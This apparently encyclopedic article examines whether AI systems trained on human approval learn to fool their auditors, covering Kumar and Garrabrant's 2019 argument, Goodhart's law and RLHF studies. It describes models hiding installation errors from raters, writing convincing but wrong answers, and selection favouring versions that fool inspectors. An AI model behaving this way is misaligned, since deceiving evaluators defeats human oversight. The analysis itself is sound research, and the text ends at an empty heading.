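# Overfitting to and perverse use of human models in AGI training

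## What human models are and why some researchers want to avoid them

A human model is any representation inside an AI system that predicts what people prefer, judge, think or do. It is explicit if developers built it for that purpose and implicit if it arose as a by-product of training for something else. Much of the usefulness of assistants that converse or act on instructions comes from human models, since a system that can predict what a person meant by a vague request can carry it out. *Human model information* is the information about people that such a representation contains and that the system can use.

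Some AI safety researchers consider it hazardous for a system to have information about people. The system may overfit to a human model by producing what people approve of at the expense of what is good. A fault in its design, code or training may also lead to perverse use, which is harmful behaviour that depends on what the system knows about people. This form of the argument comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group where Garrabrant was a fellow. They wanted more research on how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work, safe without human models.

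### Actual preferences and evaluation procedures

Nobody knows how to write down what people value in enough detail for a machine to act on it, so much safety research has the system learn about values from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant point to a gap in this approach between *actual preferences* and *evaluation procedures*. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, and people may not have full access to them. An evaluation procedure is a stand-in for those preferences, such as approval after a limited look at a result. Human models, as their post uses the term, capture evaluation procedures.

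Their example is a highly accurate model of yes/no approval, which predicts whether people would say yes to an outcome based on its description. Suppose the description is of a pension scheme that looks generous but will run out of money in thirty years. If most people who read the description would say yes, then "yes" is the correct prediction, even though the scheme is bad. More training data would not help, because the model already predicts approval correctly. The problem is that people can approve of a description without actually wanting the outcome.

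No explicit human model yet comes close to the accuracy of the predictor in the 2019 example, though psychologists are trying to build one. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes Centaur, which Binz and colleagues made by training the language model Llama 3.1 further on behaviour from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur matched human behaviour better than existing cognitive models did, including on some tasks absent from its training data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, Chiron, trained to predict the answers and choices of individual people from their questionnaires, essays and posts. Chiron's accuracy averaged 0.504 over 29 domains of behaviour, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose language models.

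### How a system acquires information about people

Human-written text is the broadest channel through which AI systems acquire human models. A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and a good guess at the next sentence of a letter draws on what the writer knows and wants. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) recounts Andreas's 2022 argument that language models can infer the intentions, beliefs and goals of whoever likely produced a text.

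It is hard to tell whether language models also form a model of the person they are talking to. In 2024 researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity, on the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes recovered a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies up to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the surface wording of the conversations, with no language model involved, did almost as well, at 0.91 to 0.98. The conversations were role-play written to display each attribute, so the probes may have been detecting little more than vocabulary.

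Changing the representation and measuring the effect gives better evidence. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes from education to intent. They then trained a small map to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers, from which a second copy of the model had to reproduce the answers without seeing the conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, editing those numbers towards a chosen value of an attribute flipped 78 per cent of the answers about it, compared with 21 per cent for a comparable edit to the raw internal state and 13 per cent for a random edit. Editing the user's inferred intent also changed whether the model refused the same harmful request.

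On average, the edits also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes. Holmov and colleagues tested only models that had gone through instruction tuning, a later stage of training on examples of requests and responses, so their experiment cannot show how much of the user model came from raw text and how much from later training. Still, these networks contain a representation of the user that nobody deliberately built and that affects what they do.

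Human feedback is a narrower channel, and a more direct one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score. In the usual formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x depends on the difference between their scores:

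P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these two stages reward modelling and fine-tuning.

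A reward model thus resembles the yes/no predictor in the 2019 post. It explicitly models an evaluation procedure, namely the choice a rater makes with the time and information available. Fine-tuning transfers some of the reward model's information about this procedure to the language model, which retains it after developers stop using the reward model. As Ye and colleagues observe, such training rewards answers that annotators judge helpful or socially desirable, and it does not require the system to track how individuals differ. The system can therefore learn a good deal about what wins approval but rather little about any particular person.

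Tasks also carry information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of designing a mass transit system, which is hard even to specify without saying something about passengers. They add that abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever composed them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gives this source of information the most weight. He wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2019 that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems, so a useful system must take in a lot of information from them. A system that understands all of that information, he argued, has a human model, perhaps an implicit one.

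Shah refined the point in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, which Bensinger (2021) transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on what the system is for and less on where its feedback comes from, so people could oversee the training of a physics system without it learning much about them. Garrabrant replied that oversight itself gives the system information about people. Shah largely agreed that a system learns more about the people giving feedback when they judge how it reached a result than when they judge only the result.

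### Mutual information

Kumar and Garrabrant state their case in terms of *mutual information*, a quantity from information theory that measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They give no formula. The standard one, for variables X and Y, is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and the result is in bits. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so by coincidence.

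If someone tosses two fair coins separately, each of the four possible pairs has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. Every fraction is therefore 1, every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If they instead toss one coin and lay the other beside it with the same face up, only two pairs can occur, each with probability 1/2. For each pair, the fraction is (1/2) / (1/4) = 2 and its logarithm is 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit, and seeing one coin is enough to know the other. If they lay the second coin the wrong way up one time in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits.

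Laying the second coin with the *opposite* face up also gives 1 bit, because mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another, whether or not they agree. A system that always worked against people's preferences would have as much mutual information with those preferences as one that served them perfectly. This is part of why Kumar and Garrabrant worry about faults in systems that hold such information.

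A system can share information with its judges without modelling people, however, if it does good work and they judge well. The design of a bridge and the verdict of a competent inspector, for example, will tend to go together because both depend on whether the bridge would stand. The troubling part is any connection that remains, with the quality of the work held fixed, between what the system produces and what its judges happen to like or overlook. Garrabrant has since said that he did not intend mutual information as the test of whether a system models people, and meant only that a workable test might share some intuition with it.

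### The 2019 proposal

*Thoughts on Human Models* proposes isolation, "preserving independence of the system from human model information". Kumar and Garrabrant meant it to mitigate two problems. The first is that audits become less independent, because people check a system's work with their own judgement, and the check is worth less if training has already fitted the system to that judgement. The second is that a malfunction could do more harm if it draws on knowledge of people. The post raises two further concerns, that a system might simulate minds that can suffer and that it might give rise to unintended agent-like subsystems. These rest on a different argument, that modelling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like.

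Kumar and Garrabrant wanted work on isolation to continue alongside work that relies on human models, and said that their arguments were not decisive. They thought isolation was neglected, since most practical safety proposals of the time had human modelling built in. These included debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and value learning, in which a system infers what people want. Research that avoided human models tended to be theoretical, like MIRI's own. A proposal of the same period from the Future of Humanity Institute, for replacing unitary AI agents with a broad set of AI services, also used "strong models of human (dis)approval" to guide those services.

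Kumar and Garrabrant saw two ways to act on their concern. Researchers could favour kinds of AI that are less likely to develop human models by default, such as systems that learn in virtual worlds instead of from human text and video. They could also develop safety methods that need no human model, such as containment or measures of a system's side effects, so that these are ready if a capable system without human models is ever built. Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early in a design whether human modelling is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all.

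### The behaviorist genie

An earlier idea also sought safety by limiting what an AI knows about minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI barred from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Arbital uses "genie" to mean a system that carries out limited goals set by its user. A behaviorist genie might understand matter well enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology while knowing almost nothing about its programmers. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, from a time when scientists looked down on discussing the inner details of the mind.

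Arbital gives four reasons for the restriction. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be sentient, so running or deleting it could be wrong. An AI that understands its programmers can deceive and manipulate them. An AI that understands AI minds can more easily improve itself beyond what its makers intended. Such an AI might also model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which Arbital considers dangerous in itself. Only the reason about programmers is close to the core of the 2019 proposal, and none of the four concerns the independence of audits. The restriction also differs in scope, since it covers models of artificial minds, including the system's own, but allows crude models of people if the models belong to the approved class.

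The entry describes several difficulties with this restriction. The designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the system was modelling a human or anything that humans partly affect, which includes much of what is on Earth. Human monitors could approve each new subject by hand, but they would struggle to keep up with a system that opened a new one every second. Even if the restriction worked, it would rule out some obvious ways for a system to learn what people value.

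Alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised two objections in the comments on Arbital's entry. He would find it shocking if people gave up so much effectiveness for the sake of safety, and he doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. If developers could control an AI only as long as it never started modeling people, he thought this would indicate a bug so deep that it would "probably bite you one way or another". Kumar and Garrabrant, by contrast, assume that the first AGI may well contain faults its builders have not found, even if the theory behind it is sound. They would prefer that such a faulty system contain as little information as possible about the people around it.

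## Overfitting to human approval and the loss of independent audits

People who do not fully trust an AI system can inspect its outputs before relying on them. Overfitting to a human model weakens this check, because the system has learned to win the same human approval that the inspectors use to judge its outputs.

*Thoughts on Human Models* argues this through the example of an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers think they have probably solved the safety problems. They run the AI in a sandbox, an enclosed test environment, on data about an invented city, and then on more outlandish ones to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Each time, it produces a reasonable-looking design with supporting arguments and measurements. The developers must decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

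Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend partly on whether the developers used human modelling to build the system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developers cannot measure directly whether a design satisfies people's actual preferences, so they go by how it looks to them.
2. Some designs look good and are bad. A timetable might work on paper, for example, but leave no slack for a broken-down train.
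3. A system with a human model can learn what wins approval as well as what makes a network run well.
4. A bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good design.
5. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality when the system has a human model than when it does not.

In principle, a system could also make the opposite error and produce excellent designs that nobody likes. But the developers would reject those, so any error that survives their inspection is likely to be a bad design that looks good.

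Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for a test. A student's score is a fairly good sign of what they know if they studied the material, but if they studied past tests instead, it shows how well they pass tests, and the higher it climbs, the less it reflects their knowledge. The human model corresponds to the past tests, actual preferences to the material, and the audit to the test itself. The analogy also suggests a limit to the problem, since past tests contain real questions and a student who works through enough of them will learn some of the subject.

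### Why more data does not cure it

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches chance patterns in the sample it learned from and then does worse on new data. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives the example of an analyst with data on 1,000 people and 2,000 genes who reports whichever gene correlates most strongly with weight change. The correlation will tend to be weaker in a new group of people, because the analyst chose the gene for a correlation that was partly due to chance. The analyst can reduce this error by using a larger sample and detect it by testing the gene on a fresh one.

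Neither remedy works against overfitting to human approval. In the pension example, the model already predicted approval correctly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the rater sees only part of what the system does, standard training favours whatever behaviour looks best to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons.

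In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If an installation fails visibly, the rater marks it down. If the log contains no message about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who seldom suspects a hidden failure will prefer the clean log, and training will teach the assistant to suppress errors. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this, because they would show the same preference.

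Lang and colleagues showed that such training can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the system improves its apparent performance by making the rater overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the system gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with detail the rater would rather not read. They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any suboptimal behaviour this training settles on has at least one of these faults.

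A system can overfit in both senses. A new panel might notice the bad designs if the system learned the quirks of twelve particular inspectors, but would approve them if the system learned to exploit something that nearly everyone overlooks.

### Goodhart's law

Kumar and Garrabrant call the failure a case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. His original claim was that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down when people start using it as a means of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four mechanisms:

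- **Regressional:** choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for errors in the proxy. If quality and error vary equally and independently, each along a bell curve, a design that scores two points above average will on average be only one point better.
- **Extremal:** the proxy works over the usual range and breaks down beyond it. Inspectors who judge ordinary proposals well may be lost when they face one unlike any they have seen.
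- **Causal:** someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters grades.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the choice of proxy.

Overfitting to a human model is a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is human approval and the system's information about people lets it raise approval separately from quality. Regressional error affects any system whose work people judge imperfectly, even one with no human model. A human model adds a causal route, because a system that can predict what inspectors look for can change a design's appearance without fixing its faults. This can happen even if the system has no goals of its own.

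Goodhart's law does not imply that optimising a proxy always makes things worse. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi note in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that recent formal work tries to separate the cases where it helps with the real goal from those where it does harm. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two previously correlated tests will then probably correlate less, though the pupils may be no worse off. Using a proxy as a target can therefore make it much less useful as evidence before it harms anyone, which matters if the proxy is meant for deciding what to build.

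### The argument in numbers

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose the transit system produces 100 designs, of which 20 are good, and inspectors pass 90 per cent of the good ones. The table compares a system whose bad designs pass 10 per cent of the time with one that has learned to make 80 per cent of them pass.

| | 10% of bad designs pass | 80% of bad designs pass |
|---|---|---|
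| Good designs that pass | 18 | 18 |
| Bad designs that pass | 8 | 64 |
| All designs that pass | 26 | 82 |
| Chance that a passed design is good | 69% | 22% |

Both systems produce the same number of good designs, but inspectors can hardly tell which of the second system's designs are good. Passing inspection raises the chance that one of its designs is good from 20 per cent to only 22 per cent. The mutual information between the inspectors' verdict and a design's quality is about 0.36 bits for the first system and about 0.01 bits for the second. Developers who judged the systems by their pass rates would think the second was three times better.

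The figures also help to correct Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that human modelling makes independent audits harder by raising the mutual information between a system's outputs and human judgement. Some of that information comes from good work and sound judgement, as with the bridge and its inspector. If the first system improved until 80 of its 100 designs were good, and bad ones still passed 10 per cent of the time, inspectors would approve 74 designs instead of 26, and 97 per cent of those would be good. The inspectors' check would be as independent as before, even though the system's work would suit them far better.

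The condition that matters holds real quality fixed. An audit is independent of a system if

P(pass | quality, system) = P(pass | quality)

This means a bad design from this system is no more likely to pass than an equally bad design from any other source. The system in the second column does not meet this condition, because its bad designs pass eight times as often as the other system's.

Russo and Zou found a mathematical relationship of the same kind. Suppose an analyst calculates many estimates and chooses one to report. On average, the reported figure will differ from the true one by no more than

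σ √(2I)

where σ measures the spread of the random errors in the estimates, and I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates' errors, calculated with natural logarithms. If the analyst decides in advance which estimate to report, I is 0 and there is no bias. If the analyst picks the highest of 20 estimates that contain nothing but noise, I is the logarithm of 20 and the bound is about 2.4σ. Russo and Zou call this dependence on errors "bad" information, to distinguish it from the real signal in the data.

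By the same reasoning, a system could use any amount of information about what makes a transit network good without damaging the audit, but using information about its inspectors' mistakes would damage it. The parallel is incomplete because Russo and Zou define noise as whatever changes when someone repeats the study with new data. Their result therefore applies better to the quirks of one panel of inspectors than to a blind spot that all inspectors share.

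### In-loop and outer-loop optimisation

A system can come to fool its inspectors even if it has no human model. Suppose it produces a flawed design in the sandbox, and the inspectors notice. The developers reject the design, debug the system and try again. After enough rounds, they may end up with a version whose flaws the inspectors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this selection by developers *outer-loop optimisation*. *In-loop optimisation* is selection by the training or search process itself, for example by generating many designs and favouring those that a human model predicts people will like.

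Kumar and Garrabrant consider outer-loop pressure weaker and less worrying, partly because it acts less often. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so ten audits can give developers at most ten bits about how to satisfy the auditors. Training on 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers could supply up to 100,000 bits.

Even so, a few audits can strongly favour versions of the system that fool people, if some already do. Suppose that 5 per cent of versions have learned to make 80 per cent of their bad designs pass. With the figures from the table, an ordinary version then passes an audit 26 per cent of the time and a fooling version 82 per cent of the time. If the developers start with 1,000 versions, audit a new design from each in every round, and keep only the versions that pass, about 247 ordinary versions and 41 fooling ones remain after the first audit. The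 fooling versions make up 14 per cent of those left. After three audits, about 17 ordinary versions and 28 fooling ones remain, and the fooling share is 62 per cent. A design that passes the first audit has a 63 per cent chance of being good, but a design that passes the third has only a 40 per cent chance.

This example assumes that all versions are equally good at designing networks and that the inspectors never improve. If versions differed in skill, better design would also raise a version's chance of passing. But an honest version whose designs were good 80 per cent of the time would pass only 74 per cent of audits, which is less often than a fooling version whose designs were good 20 per cent of the time.

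Chatbot developers already select on human votes in this way. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could privately test several variants of a model there and publish only the highest-scoring one. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. This selection can reward quality, lucky votes or skill at pleasing voters, and no one can tell from the final score alone how much each contributed.

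Statisticians face a similar problem when they analyse the same data repeatedly. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains that standard theory assumes researchers choose their tests before collecting the data, but that in practice they often choose new tests after seeing earlier results. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, reviews work showing that limiting how much information earlier analyses reveal also limits the bias in later ones. Something similar may be true of audits, because a rejection with a full list of reasons gives developers more to fit the next version to than a bare "no" does. But developers also need those reasons to repair the system.

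### Rejecting a system or training it to pass

Another view is that the two forms of optimisation differ in kind as well as in strength. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes hypothetical developers whose ideas for training an aligned AI (one that pursues the aims they intend) work only 10 per cent of the time. They also have a test that 90 per cent of aligned systems pass and 90 per cent of misaligned systems fail. A small adjustment would make any failing system pass.

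If the developers train systems to pass the test, the post estimates that the resulting system will still have only about a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, because training will probably make the small adjustment and leave the misalignment in place. If they instead save the test for the end, discard any system that fails and start again with another idea, the first system to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned systems would pass for every 100 they try.

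The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence into French, and anyone who manages it probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing both the prize and the sentence. The first passer-by can look up the translation and collect the money, so the test no longer picks out French speakers.

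Real developers fall somewhere between these cases. They use earlier results to choose their next idea rather than drawing it at random, so they can overfit to a test they never train on. The post accepts this but says it is much less of a problem in practice. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that successive attempts are not independent. If one idea fails, the others are more likely to be bad too, because they come from the same people and rely on the same understanding.

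The reply's main objection is that training on a test can improve a system as well as spoil the test. The chance that a system which passes is aligned depends on two things, which it combines in Bayes' rule:

odds of aligned after passing = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of aligned before

Training to pass may reduce the fraction in brackets, but it may also raise the odds on the right, and the net effect depends on which changes more. In the transit example, with 80 per cent of bad designs passing, the share of good designs would have to rise from 20 to 67 per cent for a passing design to be as likely to be good as it was originally. That is a big improvement, but not an absurd one. The inspectors would then add little, since a design would have a 67 per cent chance of being good before inspection and a 69 per cent chance after passing. The developers would be relying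 almost entirely on the training, with hardly any means of finding out if it had gone wrong.

Experiments are needed to determine how much training on approval changes both the quality of work and the pass rate of bad work.

### Would a better human model solve the problem?

People do not want to be wrong about a design, and they especially do not want to be fooled. A good enough model of their preferences would include this. It might seem that a system with such a model would avoid designs that merely look good, and that the real danger comes from human models that are too crude.

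Kumar and Garrabrant raise this point themselves, and reply that developers would have to rely heavily on the system having correctly learned the preference not to be fooled. This is somewhat circular, since developers hold an audit because they are unsure whether they have built the system properly. An audit that is trustworthy only if the system has learned not to fool people cannot provide much reassurance that the system has learned this. Approval data also make the preference hard to learn, because people who have been successfully fooled still approve, and their dislike of being fooled shows up only if they later find out.

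Lang and colleagues tested how much a correct human model would help, using two small software-installation tasks, each in two settings, with a simulated rater. Standard training, which assumed that the rater saw everything, found the best behaviour in none of the four cases. Training that accounted for what the rater could see and believe found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

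In the remaining case, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had added the command to suppress error messages, so the rater's choices revealed only an average value for the two outcomes. Neither more comparisons nor a perfect model of how the rater judges could show that the rater minded one outcome more than the other, because that preference never affected the rater's choices.

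The researchers also knew exactly what their simulated rater believed, an advantage developers would lack. They proved that small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors, as long as the rater's choices contain enough information to determine what the rater values. But they point out that people in complicated situations do not form beliefs about every detail.

Better human models can therefore reduce the problem, and sometimes remove it. Better-informed inspectors can also help, up to a point. If the transit inspectors knew that 80 per cent of bad designs now passed, they would correctly put the chance that an approved design was good at 22 per cent instead of 69 per cent. But they still could not tell which 18 of the 82 approved designs were good.

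### Shared blind spots without a human model

The opposite objection is that a system with no human model might still share its inspectors' blind spots. It might have learned from past transit networks, which similar inspectors approved. Or some faults might be hard for anyone to see, such as a weakness that appears only in a once-a-century flood.

A blind spot that a system shares with its inspectors is less harmful than a learned ability to exploit one. Suppose the system from the first column of the table discards 60 of its 80 bad designs before anyone sees them, all for faults the inspectors would have caught. That leaves 20 good designs and 20 bad ones, including the 8 whose faults the inspectors cannot see. The inspectors pass 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, as before, so a design that passes still has a 69 per cent chance of being good. The danger is that inspectors become overconfident.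 If they knew that half the designs were good and believed that they still caught 90 per cent of the bad ones, they would put the chance at 90 per cent.

The problem is more serious when the system's objective omits the same things the inspectors overlook. Suppose the developers tell the system to minimise average journey time, and the inspectors judge designs mainly by the same measure. Neither group considers how far wheelchair users must travel to reach a station with a lift. The system may then remove lifts wherever this saves money for faster trains, and the inspectors will approve. As the system gets better at its task, its bad designs will pass more often, even though it contains no representation of any inspector.

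Kumar and Garrabrant could answer that the objective itself is human model information, because it reflects what people thought to measure. This would preserve the link between human models and the loss of independent audits. But then almost any system that people give a task to would contain some of the information Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep out.

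## Experiments on training for human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves three quantities that can differ: the score a reward model gives an answer, the rating a person gives it, and how good the answer actually is. A system can raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward model, for instance by writing very long answers if the model has learned to favour length. An independent human audit will often catch this, because people who read the answers notice that something is wrong. But if the system exploits errors that people themselves make, the audit fails because the answers look good to everyone who checks them.

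Researchers have measured the exploitation of reward models fairly precisely, because they can do so without recruiting human participants. Evidence on the exploitation of human evaluators is more limited, and some of it is disputed.

### Exploiting errors in a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers to avoid the cost of human labels. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels.

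They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and optimised models. This divergence is a standard measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have shifted. If the gold score starts at zero, its later value R is approximately

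best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs how fast the true score improves at first and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back down. In best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The KL divergence in this case is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is possible to work out what the curve means for a given number of answers. If α were 1 and β were 0.4, picking the best of about 12 answers would give the best results, and picking the best of about 1,400 would be no better than taking one at random.

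The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data both reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a 6-billion-parameter language model did not exploit the proxy more than a 1.2-billion-parameter model did. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers compared only two sizes and warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

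The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement learning formula fits methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons. That work used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve may not matter much. It is also unclear how the curve depends on the amount of human data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

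Regressional error, which comes from selecting for noise, cannot explain the fall in the true score, because with normally distributed noise it would only slow the score's growth. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal error, which occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

One remedy is to collect labels on the new kinds of answer and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add βd log k to the final true score, at least for moderate k. But fresh labels from the same people would repeat their mistakes. The experiment could not show this, because its gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.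 Their curve therefore describes a system that overfits to a poor model of approval, whereas in the pension example the model of approval was accurate and the approval itself was mistaken.

### Exploiting errors that people make

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real evaluators. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks with known correct results. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

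For question answering, the researchers used two reward models. They trained a task-specific one on people's judgements of similar answers and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

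Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each question-answering output, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. For both tasks, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected judgements of outputs from the model before and after training. The evaluators did not know which model they were judging and earned more if they judged correctly.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
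|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it comes close to measuring what matters for an audit, the probability that bad work passes. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

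Evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the outputs had become harder to fault. The original question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, whereas the trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was difficult to read. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests for that problem.

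Other researchers took this as evidence about ordinary training. For example, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cited it as an experimental complement to Lang and colleagues' proofs about raters who see only part of what a system does.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll meant to build on the experiment, but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the question-answering task, the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward models did not receive the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have distinguished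 correct answers from incorrect ones. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original model had stayed near 50. When they kept the new language model but removed the passage, accuracy remained close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing passage therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but may not be the only reason the original model went wrong.

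Wen and colleagues said that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since nobody can check a long article properly in three minutes. It is a weaker defence of the shortened passages, because developers who want correct answers have no reason to hide the text from the system producing them.

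Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three settings and did not recruit human evaluators. For programming, they found that the training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. This may have encouraged the dense code that fooled evaluators, but they did not retrain that model. Better accuracy also does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

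A rough calculation shows why accuracy and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept both matter. Suppose training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, as in the replication, and the share of wrong answers accepted from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as in the original study. Suppose also that evaluators accept 80 per cent of correct answers throughout. The chance that an accepted answer is correct would then rise from 62 to 75 per cent. But the evaluators' check would add only 3 percentage points to the chance that an answer was correct, compared with 13 before training.

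The original study is therefore best read as showing what happens when a system cannot learn to do a task well and its judges cannot check the result. The same could well be true of future systems working on problems too hard for them. The study is not good evidence that training on human feedback misleads people by default.

In another experiment, approval and misleading language rose together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a language model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80 per cent of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48 per cent increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more of each kind of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a false impression. The responses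 may have improved in other ways, so these figures do not show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

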